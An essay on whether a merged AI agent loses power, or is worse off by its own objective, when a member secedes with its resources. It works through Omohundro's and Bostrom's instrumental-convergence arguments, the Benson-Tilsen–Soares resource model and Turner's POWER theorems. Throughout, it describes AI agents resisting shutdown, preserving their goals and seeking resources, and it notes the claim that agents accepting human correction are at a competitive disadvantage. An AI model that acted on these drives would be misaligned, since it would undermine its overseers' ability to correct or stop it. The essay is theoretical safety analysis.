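# Does a merged AI agent lose power when a member secedes?

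## Merged agents and members that leave

AI agents are systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Several of them may find it worthwhile to merge by pooling their compute, assets and data and letting a single decision-maker use the whole pool for a single objective. That decision-maker is a joint agent, and each agent that merged into it is a member. A member secedes if it later becomes separate again and takes its compute, assets and data with it. Does the remaining joint agent then lose power, and if so, is it worse off by the standard of its own objective?

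No such agent exists yet, and most writing about merging is theoretical. It comes largely from decision theory, the study of how an agent with given goals and beliefs should choose.

### Two ways to merge

In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Dai (2008) began with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts, and missing deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging saves some of these costs but adds agency costs, the ongoing expense of getting managers and staff to act in the owners' interest.

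Two AIs face the same choice, but they can avoid ongoing agency costs by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and handing it all their information and physical assets. A utility function gives every outcome a number, which is higher the more the agent values that outcome. The successor has no interests apart from the objective its builders gave it, so they only have to check once, during construction, that it will pursue what they agreed on. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

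The other route leaves the original agents in place. Each changes its own utility function to the agreed compromise, so that they all maximise the same thing. Dai expected this to work just as well, provided that someone, such as a third party everyone trusts, can verify and enforce the change. But once mergers had left only two large groups, it was unclear to him who the third party would be. Building a successor avoids this problem, and Dai thought it possible that any society of AIs would merge voluntarily into one.

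How agents merge affects whether a member can later leave. Agents that changed their own utility functions still exist as separate systems, perhaps on their old hardware, so they are able to leave. But an agent that has wholly adopted the common objective has no motive to leave unless leaving serves that objective. Agents that built a successor may have shut down after the handover, and then a member can become separate again only if the successor restores it from a saved copy and returns its share. Secession is therefore realistic mainly where the parties provided for it when they merged, or where the merger was incomplete.

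### Why agents would merge, and why they might refuse

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a case for merging in a passage reproduced in *values handshakes*, an entry on the forum LessWrong. In his example, an AI from Earth that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets an AI from the Andromeda galaxy that wants thumbtacks. They could fight, but the loser would face destruction, both sides would spend resources on weapons, the weakened winner would be vulnerable to others, and a losing superintelligence might do something terrible before it was destroyed. If both can predict who would win, fighting is also pointless. If they agree that the paperclip AI has a 60 percent chance of winning, they can instead both rewrite themselves into one AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

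A treaty that split the universe would also avoid the war. Alexander preferred the merger because the joint agent can put every resource to its best use without trading, and because the members would face any third party together. Advantages like these make up the pooling gain, which is how much more the members' resources achieve together than apart. If there is no pooling gain, the members give up little by separating.

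Dai returned to the subject in 2019 with *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, which argued that AIs will probably coordinate more easily than humans can, and on a larger scale, and that this ability will help make them competitive. An AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it might then be at a disadvantage, since it would be hard to merge with one that doesn't. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, from the same year, argues that copies of one artificial general intelligence, all serving the same person, could run far larger parts of an economy than any company owns now, even without explicit utility functions.

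Some agents would still turn down a merger. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) worked through two cases. Both depend on expected utility, which standard decision theory tells an agent to maximise. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

Two AIs find a locked safe. Trying a combination costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 units of utility and could get 2 units by spending the dollar on something else. Each is 90 percent sure it knows the combination, so it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from a try, which makes the try worth the dollar. But they have different combinations in mind. An AI that merged the two and averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance. It would expect only 1.35 units from a try, so it would leave the safe alone. Both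 AIs can work this out beforehand, so neither will merge.

Conflicting goals can have the same effect. In Dai's other case, one AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and nothing otherwise; its counterpart has the same goal for staples. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for instance by fighting a ruinous war or by converting half the universe each. A successor that adds up the two utilities will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, however slight the difference. The AI with the less likely goal gains nothing from this merger, so it refuses. It would agree to something near an even chance for each side, but a successor that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a lottery between two outcomes to the better outcome. Dai took this as a sign that the standard notion of rationality, made for individuals,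 doesn't suit an agent that has to represent a group.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who works on the theory of agency, doubts that agents would fully merge in the first place. A joint agent that acts consistently needs a single will behind all its decisions. If the parties can only form that will from among themselves, one of them ends up holding the power and promising to consider the others' interests. That party then has little incentive to keep its promise. The others can foresee this, so they won't hand over control. Ngo expects each agent to keep some power and accept the resulting inefficiency, much as countries accept the waste of democratic competition because they don't trust anyone to rule alone.

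Dai's check during construction works if everyone can read the successor's objective, because then nobody has to take it on trust. Ngo accepts this for an AI whose code contains an explicit utility function. But a neural network that nobody can interpret has no objective that members can read, so they would again have to trust it. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that researchers can interpret only in part, so Ngo has the stronger position for systems like them.

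His doubt also suggests why members might insist on an exit right, which would let them secede when they choose. A member that can leave with its share depends less on the goodwill of whoever makes the decisions.

### What counts as secession

Suppose agents A, B and C merge. A contributes 50 units to the pool, and B and C contribute 25 each, where a unit is some fixed bundle of compute, assets and data. The joint agent has 100 units. It keeps 75 if C secedes with its share, and 50 if A does.

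Discussions of AI agents' incentives usually concern shutdown, which differs from secession. When someone switches the joint agent off, all 100 units may survive, but the joint agent no longer uses them. After C secedes, the joint agent is still running and pursuing its objective, but with fewer resources. An argument that an agent has reason to avoid shutdown therefore doesn't show whether it has reason to mind a member leaving.

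It also isn't secession when the joint agent expels C and keeps C's 25 units. The pool stays at 100, though the joint agent may lose C's skills if it can't reproduce them. Whether or not this is just, it reduces the joint agent's capacities much less than if C left with everything it put in.

The members can also stay together and change their member weights, the factors that multiply each member's utility in the joint agent's objective. For example, A, B and C might have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and agree to change them to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. This transfers no resources, so the joint agent can still do everything it could before, but it will now choose somewhat different actions.

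A secession can also change the joint agent's weights, if the agent drops C's interests from its objective once C has gone. The departure of 25 units changes what the joint agent can do, while the new weights change the standard by which it judges the result. Anyone judging whether the agent "lost" therefore has to specify which standard they are using.

### Less power, and worse off

An agent's final goal is what it values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else. If the joint agent's final goal is to prove theorems, it will want electricity to run the computers that search for proofs, but it would lose interest in electricity if it could get proofs without it. Electricity is also useful for many other final goals. Instrumental convergence is the claim, most associated with Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, that some instrumental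 goals serve a wide range of final goals.

Formal work on power often replaces goals with reward functions, which assign a value to each state of the world an agent may be in. For example, a reward function might give 1 to every state in which a certain warehouse is full and 0 to every other state. The agent collects reward at each step and tries to make the total large, so here it tries to fill the warehouse soon and keep it full.

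The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards contribute to the total. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. For example, if C's share includes a half-built power station that will bring the joint agent a reward of 100 in ten steps, the station is worth about 90 today when γ is 0.99, but only about 0.1 when γ is 0.5. If C secedes and takes the station, a patient joint agent (γ near 1) therefore loses nearly the full 100, while a very impatient one loses almost nothing.

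When a member leaves with its share, we can ask whether the joint agent has less power afterwards, and whether that is a loss by the agent's own objective. Power here means, roughly, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, regardless of which one the agent has. Alexander Turner's measure, POWER, makes this exact by averaging over many reward functions. An agent's objective is only one goal in that range, so it would be surprising if the two questions always had the same answer.

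A joint agent can lose power without losing utility. Suppose its final goal is to keep an archive of historical records readable for a century. Its utility is 1 if the archive lasts and 0 if it doesn't. The work takes 60 units, and more than 60 makes no difference. When C secedes, the pool falls from 100 units to 75. The joint agent then has less power in a plain sense, because it can no longer take on a project that requires 90 units and, assuming it gained nothing from C's departure, no new project has come within reach. Its utility is still 1, because it never wanted the bigger project and the archive is as safe as before.

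The result depends on who leaves. If A secedes instead, 50 units remain, the archive fails, and the joint agent goes from complete success to complete failure by its own standard. The result also depends on 60 units being enough for certain. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an accident destroys 20 units. The archive would survive the accident if the pool shrank from 100 units to 80, but not if it shrank from 75 to 55. C's departure then lowers the joint agent's expected utility from 1 to 0.99, because C's 25 units served as a reserve.

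## What the basic AI drives imply about losing a member

The archive agent could still achieve its goal after losing C because it needed fewer than 75 units. According to the best-known arguments about what AI agents would want, few agents are likely to have goals that are so easy to achieve.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) restated the argument with a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games against good players. The robot doesn't value money or survival for their own sake, but money buys chess books and tutoring, extra computers help it search for good moves, and it can't win games once someone unplugs it. If it maximises expected utility,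 it will pursue money and compute and try to stay switched on. Little in this reasoning depends on chess, so Omohundro expected the same of systems with most other goals.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) also gave a reason to think that advanced systems will maximise expected utility. He described an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, spending time and energy without improving its position by its own standard. A system that can modify itself has an incentive to remove such flaws.

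Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave instrumental convergence its standard formulation. He argued that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to file them. Similarly, a joint agent could have reason to mind C's departure without feeling attached to C.

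### Which drives a secession engages

Secession conflicts most directly with the drive to acquire resources. Omohundro expected systems to try to acquire resources early, because they can then use them for longer and stop others from using them first. When a member leaves, the joint agent loses both advantages. If it has ten years of work ahead of it, it loses more when C leaves in the first year than in the ninth. Another agent, possibly a competitor, also gains control of C's units.

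In Omohundro's account, the self-protection drive makes the chess robot resist being unplugged, and also makes it try to prevent damage to itself or the loss of its resources. Secession triggers this drive only through the loss of resources, since the joint agent keeps running. The 25 units already include that loss, so counting it separately would be a mistake.

Most systems will also try to preserve their utility functions. If someone tried to make the chess robot value checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. C's departure alone doesn't change the joint agent's utility function, so this drive comes into play only if the remaining members rewrite that function, for instance by dropping C's interests. Secession may also threaten the utility function indirectly. Omohundro thought that a very poor system might accept payment for modifying its goals to promote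 a marketer's products, and a secession that left the joint agent that poor could lead it to make a similar deal.

The drive towards efficiency affects how much a joint agent loses when a member secedes. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", a system should distribute its resources so that an extra unit would add the same expected utility wherever it went. If one subsystem could do more with an extra unit than the others, the system gains by shifting resources to it. After C leaves, the joint agent can redistribute its remaining 75 units and give up the least valuable uses first. Suppose its output grows with the square root of the pool, so that each additional unit adds less than the one before. The agent then loses about 13 percent of its output when C takes a quarter of the pool, and would lose about 29 percent if A took its half.

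These figures assume diminishing returns. If the members' resources were so much more productive together that output grew with the square of the pool, C's departure would reduce output by about 44 percent. When the gain from pooling is large, a member's exit can reduce output by more than its share of the pool.

### Whether losing a member resembles dying

A system can protect itself by making copies of itself. Omohundro noted that when many copies are running, the loss of any one is "less catastrophic". A joint agent that loses a member may seem similarly protected, since most of it remains.

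Losing C is only partly like losing a copy. When a copy is lost, the remaining copies can do whatever it did, but C's 25 units may include things that A and B lack. In another respect, C's departure is milder than the destruction of a copy, because C still exists and may even keep working towards the joint objective.

Bostrom argued that keeping one's final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. Software agents may be able to switch bodies or copy themselves exactly, so they needn't care much about preserving any particular implementation. If they also swap memories and skills freely, it may make more sense to tell them apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. Continuity of goals would then be a key part of survival. By this standard, the joint agent survives C's departure as long as something capable still pursues its objective.

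C might keep serving the common objective after it secedes, if it rewrote its own utility function when it merged and leaves only because leaving serves that objective. Its exit then resembles the dispersal of copies across different places, which Omohundro expected systems to seek for their own protection. But the joint agent can't be sure that C will stay committed. Omohundro argued that a copy would usually still want to preserve itself for a similar reason, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the utility function than of the other copies' commitment. If the joint agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that C keeps the objective, and C's 25 units are otherwise worth nothing to it, it can expect them to be worth 20, minus whatever pooling gain it gives up.

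Judged by the joint objective, some secessions are much like unplugging the chess robot. If one member leaves a merger of two and the other returns to its original goal, nothing pursues that objective any more.

### From lost resources to a motive

Taken together, the drives suggest an argument that joint agents will try to avoid secession:

1. More resources raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal.
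2. A member that secedes takes resources away from the joint agent.
3. So secession lowers the joint agent's chance of reaching its goal.
4. So the joint agent will act to avoid secession.

Whether more resources raise the chance of success depends on the goal, and the archive looks like a case where they don't. Bostrom answered cases of this type with the example of an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent can still use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. It has reason to keep checking as long as no other action has higher expected utility.

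The reply works, but the gain may be tiny. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that something is wrong with the paperclips, a round of checks takes 25 units, and each round cuts the remaining chance of failure by 90 percent. With 75 units, the agent can bring that chance down to 0.01 percent, and with 100 units to 0.001 percent. C's departure therefore lowers the agent's chance of success by only 0.009 percentage points.

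Bostrom made his strongest claims about resources for a superintelligent agent that has mature technology and no serious rivals. Further acquisition may often not be worth the effort for agents that can't acquire resources easily or can't turn raw resources into useful infrastructure. The same may be true of agents competing with others of similar power. Difficulty in acquiring resources matters less for secession, because the joint agent already holds C's units. But if it can't put those units to use, it loses little when they go.

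A seceding member takes resources away, but it also frees the resources the joint agent used to keep it. If C takes 25 units of compute with it and coordinating with C used 5, the joint agent loses only 20 on balance. If coordinating with C somehow used 30, the joint agent would have more compute for everything else after C left. The loss also depends on whether the joint agent can copy C's data beforehand and whether C will still trade with it.

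With those corrections, a net loss of useful resources does lower the joint agent's prospects, provided that its goal stays the same and nothing else about the secession serves that goal. The possibility of secession can also harm the joint agent when nobody leaves. Bostrom remarked that a superintelligence without rivals, if it doubted its own stability, might avoid technologies that would make its dissolution worse. Likewise, a joint agent whose members have the right to leave might forgo a useful technology because C could take it and use it against the others. The joint agent would then miss out on the technology's benefits even if C never left.

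The final step, from suffering a loss to acting against it, has drawn the most direct criticism. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's formulation joins. Goal Realization is the claim that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad argues that Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

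Even a joint agent with a single objective can have goals that hold it back, because that objective can have many terms. The builders of Dai's successor AI, for instance, could include a term for keeping agreements. Bostrom observed that an agent might adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal so that potential partners would trust it. Members worried about handing over control would have good reason to ask for this when they merge. A joint agent built this way could find C's resources very useful and still prefer to respect C's exit right.

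The last step should therefore compare the loss from secession with the loss from preventing it. Suppose the joint agent would lose 10 units of utility if C seceded, and at least 12 if it prevented the secession, perhaps because other agents would stop trusting the joint agent. It will let C go, but it will still be 10 units worse off than if C had chosen to stay. Thorstad's distinction undermines a prediction about what the joint agent will do, but it doesn't show that the secession was harmless.

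### A world of regions and resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model to make the claim that resources help more precise and to test Omohundro's reasoning. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

Their world consists of a finite number of regions, each in some state at each time step. A single agent has a pool of resources, which may include energy, matter or technology. At each step it divides some or all of the pool among the regions, without sending the same resource to two places. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it sends there. It picks one action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on its current state and that action.

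Actions can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Whatever comes back joins whatever the agent left unallocated, and together they form the next step's pool. After finitely many steps the agent halts. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final states of the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ measures how much the agent values that state. The agent considers every feasible plan and carries out one with the highest utility.

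The theorems concern regions the agent doesn't care about, meaning that Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares defined a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region that returns everything the agent puts in and at some point yields something extra. They had in mind investments like solar panels, which take energy to make but return it later. If a cheap lunch needs only resources that some optimal plan leaves idle, then at least one optimal plan draws new resources from the region. The result is weak because another optimal plan may leave the region alone.

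They got a stronger result by assuming that the extra resources are useful. Let u be the best the agent can do elsewhere without anything from the region. If a cheap lunch there supplies what the agent needs to do better than u elsewhere, then every optimal plan draws new resources from the region. This holds even if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the difference in value, to the agent, between the region's best and worst states.

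Benson-Tilsen and Soares's reasoning extends to secession, though they didn't consider it. More resources can't hurt the agent in their model, because it can always leave them idle. Any plan it can carry out with 75 units, it can also carry out with 100. If C's departure only shrinks the pool, then, it can't raise the utility of the best available plan. The departure lowers that utility exactly when every plan that was previously best needs something the agent has lost and can't replace.

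Their example, the Bit Universe, lets us quantify this. Regions consist of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the bit into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it may give some regions more weight than others.

Suppose A, B and C contribute stores of 50, 25 and 25 bits, which matter to the joint agent only as fuel. The agent cares about a separate region of 80 bits, all 0. With the full store, it burns 80 bits of fuel to turn the whole region into 1s, so its utility is 80. If C leaves with its store first, the agent has only enough fuel to convert 75 bits of the region. It can then burn two of the five remaining 0s to convert two others, which gives it a utility of 77. If A leaves instead, the agent's utility is 65. If the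 region contained only 60 bits, C's departure would not reduce the agent's utility.

Some of the model's simplifications make secession look less harmful than it would be. The agent always finds the best plan, however little compute it has, and it isn't part of the world it acts on. In a real merger, C's hardware might run part of the joint agent's reasoning, so losing C could lead to worse decisions as well as fewer resources. Utility also depends only on the final state, so a delay doesn't lower utility if the agent finishes before it halts. Other simplifications make secession look more harmful. Idle resources need no upkeep, so the agent never benefits from giving them up. The model also has only one decision-maker. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that it could represent other agents, which would include C once it leaves, only crudely, as parts of regions whose responses the agent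 can predict.

### What the agent cares about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded that a powerful agent won't leave humans alone by default. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argued that their theorems give this conclusion little support. An agent with no concern for humans would unsurprisingly treat them badly, just as Thorstad, who cares little for the welfare of coffee beans, grinds them up every morning. The harder case is an agent that cares about a region but can do more good with its resources elsewhere. Thorstad saw this as a familiar problem about trade-offs, for which philosophers have many remedies. For instance, an agent might accept moral limits on maximising value, be averse to risk, or have a utility function with an upper bound.

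The agent in the Bit Universe has no such restraint. Thorstad complained that the agent in arguments of this type is clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider the reasons against it. He also pointed out that the weights on the regions come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers. Designers who gave the human region a high weight would get an agent that moves resources into it.

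The members of a merger design the joint agent, so C could insist that the joint agent give weight to what happens to C after C leaves. Suppose C's share would add 10 units of utility if the joint agent used it elsewhere. If the joint agent values the best state of C's region only 4 units above the worst, every optimal plan still draws on that region, provided a cheap lunch is available there. If the difference is 15, the theorem no longer applies, and the joint agent may be better off by its own standard when C has the resources.

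Even a high weight might not protect C's independence. In the Bit Universe, an agent that cares about a region still burns or rearranges nearly everything in it that isn't already a 1. The joint agent would find secession acceptable by its own standard only if the members made it value C's control over its share. Because utility depends only on the final state, an exit right would affect utility only if that state included a record of whether the agent had honoured it.

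Thorstad's criticism is strong against the prediction that powerful agents would strip humanity of its resources, because that prediction depends on weights that Benson-Tilsen and Soares simply assumed. It is much weaker against the narrower claim that a smaller pool of resources can't improve the joint agent's best available result, which holds for any weights if nothing else changes.

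## Turner's measure of power before and after a secession

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, how much the joint agent loses when C leaves depends on its utility function. Someone who doesn't know that function can still ask how well, on average, the agent could achieve the objectives it might have. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) based a measure of power on that average and proved several theorems about it.

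### Markov decision processes

Their theory uses Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that makes one decision after another. A Markov decision process has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. Each state describes the whole situation at one moment, such as "C is a member and the archive is half finished". A transition function gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function and a discount rate define what the agent maximises.

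A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. Every reward function has at least one optimal policy, which yields the largest possible discounted total reward from any starting state. Turner and colleagues' main theorems are about agents that follow optimal policies.

The model has only one decision-maker. That suits a merger while it lasts, because the joint agent decides everything. After C secedes, the model treats C's behaviour as part of the environment, so the transition function has to include the probability of each action C might take. Versions of POWER for several agents instead give C its own choices.

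### The definition of POWER

Turner and colleagues write V*_R(s, γ) for the largest discounted total reward that an agent with reward function R can expect if it starts in state s. Their measure is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over some probability distribution of reward functions. The formula takes the best the agent can do for each reward function separately, then averages the results. It subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent is already there and can't change that.

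The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a discounted total into a reward per step. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step, starting with the next, has a discounted total of γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ). This total is 99 when γ is 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying it by (1 − γ)/γ gives 1, the reward per step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

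### Losing one of four end states

Turner and colleagues don't discuss secession, so this example is invented. Suppose the joint agent chooses one of m end states, reaches it at the next step and stays there permanently. The reward of each end state is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The agent goes to the end state with the highest reward and collects that reward at every step after that. Its POWER is therefore the expected value of the highest of the m rewards, which is m/(m + 1) at any discount rate.

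Suppose the joint agent can reach four end states while C is a member: a finished archive, a finished library, a full warehouse and a working power station. Its POWER is then 4/5, or 0.80. If the power station needs C's share, three end states remain after the secession and POWER is 0.75. If someone shuts the joint agent down instead, it stays in a single state forever and its POWER is 0.50, because a random reward function gives even the shutdown state an average reward of 0.5. Shutdown therefore lowers POWER by 0.30, six times the 0.05 drop from losing C.

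The loss of 0.05 is an average over all reward functions. For three quarters of them, the joint agent loses nothing because the power station is not the best end state. For the other quarter, it loses 0.20 on average, which is the expected gap between the highest and second-highest of four such numbers.

The loss also depends on the distribution of rewards, and is much larger when good outcomes are rare. Suppose there are 100 end states and C's departure removes 25. With uniform rewards, POWER falls only from 0.990 to 0.987, because the best of 75 end states is nearly as good as the best of 100. But if each end state has a 1 percent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0, POWER is the chance that at least one of them is worth 1, which falls from 0.63 to 0.53.

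POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have the reader choose a winning lottery ticket, though it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER, which uses the best policy the agent knows of. In one of their examples, the agent knows how to reach only three of five end states. With uniform rewards, the second version gives 0.75 for that agent and 0.83 for one that can find all five. If C's data contain the directions to the two harder-to-find end states and the joint agent keeps no copy, C's departure lowers the joint agent's POWER from 0.83 to 0.75 under the second version. Ordinary POWER stays the same, because all five end states are still physically reachable.

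### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends heavily on the distribution over reward functions. If the distribution consists of a single reward function that gives 1 to the shutdown state and 0 to everything else, the shutdown state has the greatest possible POWER. To get results that don't rest on one choice of distribution, they compare permutations. The reward functions they can produce by shuffling which state gets which reward form an orbit. A claim that one quantity is at least as large as another holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, the first quantity is strictly larger for at least as many reward functions as it is strictly smaller. The same definition works for distributions over reward functions.

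Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states using the visit distributions available from each. A visit distribution records how often an agent following a given policy will be in each state, with later visits discounted. If the visit distributions available from state s contain a copy of those available from s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions of rewards, at every discount rate. They contain a copy if some swap of labels between pairs of states turns every visit distribution from s′ into one available from s. Only the visit distributions from s′ that are uniquely best for some reward function need a copy. If s also offers a visit distribution that is uniquely best for some reward function and has no counterpart from s′, then the reverse claim, that s′ has at least as much POWER as s for most distributions of rewards, fails.

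In the illustration, the four end states with C contain a copy of the three without C. The joint agent therefore has at least as much POWER before the secession as after it for most distributions, including ones far from uniform.

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions in the same state, such as keeping C and letting it go. Suppose that the visit distributions that begin with keeping C contain a copy of those that begin with letting it go. Then two results follow:

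- Keeping C leads, on average, to at least as much POWER for most distributions, provided that the agent can't return to its present state after letting C go.
- Keeping C is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions, provided that the agent can reach the states that lie beyond these two actions only by taking one of them now, or another action with the same effects.

Again, the reverse claims fail if keeping C also offers something useful that has no counterpart on the other side.

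Turner and colleagues' closest example to a secession is a robot crossing a room that has a vase in it. They suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because that would strictly reduce the robot's options. After breaking it, the robot would carry on with fewer options, much like the joint agent without C.

Both propositions require an exact match, a condition that Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy. A joint agent that can leave C's units idle without loss comes close to meeting it. But if coordinating with C delays every project by a step, the agent can finish the archive sooner without C, and swapping labels doesn't remove the difference in timing. The philosopher Christian Tarsney likewise objects, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), that such theorems make substantial assumptions about the situations an agent faces.

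### Why the shutdown result doesn't carry over

Turner and colleagues' best-known conclusion, that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, rests on Corollary 6.14. The corollary is about agents that maximise their long-run average reward per step. These agents are perfectly patient (γ = 1), so they disregard rewards from states they only pass through.

Suppose such an agent can end up permanently in either state x or some other state. The corollary implies that, for most distributions of rewards, ending up somewhere other than x is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in x. The reverse claim fails if there is a third state where the agent could stay permanently.

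When a ghost catches the player in Pac-Man, the player enters a "game over" state that it can never leave. If the player stays alive, it can settle into thousands of other long-run patterns. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

This argument works because the player can't leave the "game over" state, so a player that tends not to end up there has to avoid entering it at all. Turner and colleagues warn against drawing the same conclusion about states that an agent can leave. For example, a robot that could stand still in the middle of a room forever will tend not to, but it may well pass through that spot.

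The joint agent also passes through the state that follows C's departure, and from there it can finish the archive, finish the library or fill the warehouse. The corollary implies that the agent tends not to settle in any particular one of these three end states, but the same is true of each end state it could reach with C. The corollary gives no reason to think that the agent will avoid all three.

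To compare keeping C with letting it go, we have to compare two sets of end states. Turner and colleagues prove a more general theorem that compares such sets. If two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other, the action that leads to the larger set tends to be optimal for perfectly patient agents. The theorem supports keeping C only if doing so leads to the larger set. If C's departure opened up more long-run outcomes than it closed off, the theorem would support letting C go.

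Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, a claim that would bear directly on C's share. But they don't prove this, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others. Thorstad objects that the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources needs its own argument. Any conclusion about secession drawn from the shutdown result would need one too.

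### Keeping the member or letting it go

In the illustration, a finished archive counted as the same end state whether or not C was still a member. That makes sense if the joint agent cares only about the archive. But a state in a Markov decision process describes the whole situation, so "archive finished, C a member" and "archive finished, C independent" can be two states with different rewards.

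Suppose that keeping C leads to four end states, letting it go leads to three others, and the joint agent can't reverse the choice. All seven rewards are independent and uniform, and the agent is perfectly patient. Letting C go is optimal whenever one of the three end states without C has the highest reward. That happens for 3/7 of reward functions, or about 43 percent. This fraction doesn't depend on the uniform distribution, because any seven different rewards can be assigned to the end states in 5,040 ways, and letting C go is best in 2,160 of them.

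POWER is still 0.80 with C and 0.75 without it, but the difference of 0.05 is now the net result of gains and losses. When C leaves, the agent loses about 0.22 on average for 4/7 of reward functions and gains about 0.18 for the other 3/7. The same fall in POWER can therefore come from a secession that never benefits the agent, as in the earlier version, or from one that benefits it for nearly half of reward functions.

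If the alternative to keeping C were shutdown, only one end state would compete with the four, and shutdown would be best for only 20 percent of reward functions. Turner (2022) reports in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that, in general, the more power is at stake, the larger the share of possible goals that favour seeking it. Much less power is at stake in secession than in shutdown here, so the majority of reward functions that favour keeping C is much smaller.

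The comparison changes if the joint agent can keep C now and still release it at the next step. An agent that keeps C can then reach all seven end states, and a patient agent's POWER with C rises to about 7/8, or 0.875. In this case, C's departure lowers POWER by 0.125. The agent still loses about 0.22 on average for 4/7 of reward functions, but it no longer gains in the long run for the other 3/7, because it could have released C and reached the same end states anyway.

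An agent that isn't perfectly patient may still prefer to release C at once, because waiting means it reaches the end state it wants later. If rewards are between 0 and 1, it loses at most one step's worth of the highest possible reward by waiting.

Turner and colleagues use a similar delay to show that the action leading to more POWER isn't always optimal for most reward functions. In their example, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions, and for the rest it is a detour. POWER depends on how much an agent can achieve on average, while the share of reward functions for which an action is optimal doesn't depend on the size of its advantage.

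The version that allows later release seems more realistic when the joint agent controls the decision, since it can usually let C go tomorrow as easily as today. The version without later release fits cases with a deadline, such as when C offers to leave on terms that expire at the end of the day.

### If the member can come back

So far C's departure has been permanent, but Proposition 5.5 covers changes that the agent can undo. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. At γ = 0.5 the limit is 0.5, which rules out very little.

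The proof is short. After C has left, the joint agent can spend one step getting it back and then do whatever it could have done before. In the worst case it receives only b during that step. So

POWER without C ≥ (1 − γ) × b + γ × POWER with C

If POWER with C is 0.80, b is 0 and γ is 0.99, POWER without C is at least 0.792, so the agent loses at most 0.008, compared with 0.05 when C leaves for good. If bringing C back takes five steps, applying the inequality repeatedly shows that the agent loses at most about 0.04.

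C's return restores what the joint agent had only if the earlier state comes back in full, which it doesn't if C has burned its fuel or sold its hardware in the meantime. Proposition 6.9's result about POWER doesn't cover a reversible secession, because it assumes that the agent can't return to its present state after letting C go.

A bigger problem is that C may have to agree to return. The proposition requires that the joint agent can bring C back with certainty by its own action. A member that left by using its exit right will normally be free to refuse, and if there is even a small chance that it will, the condition is not met.

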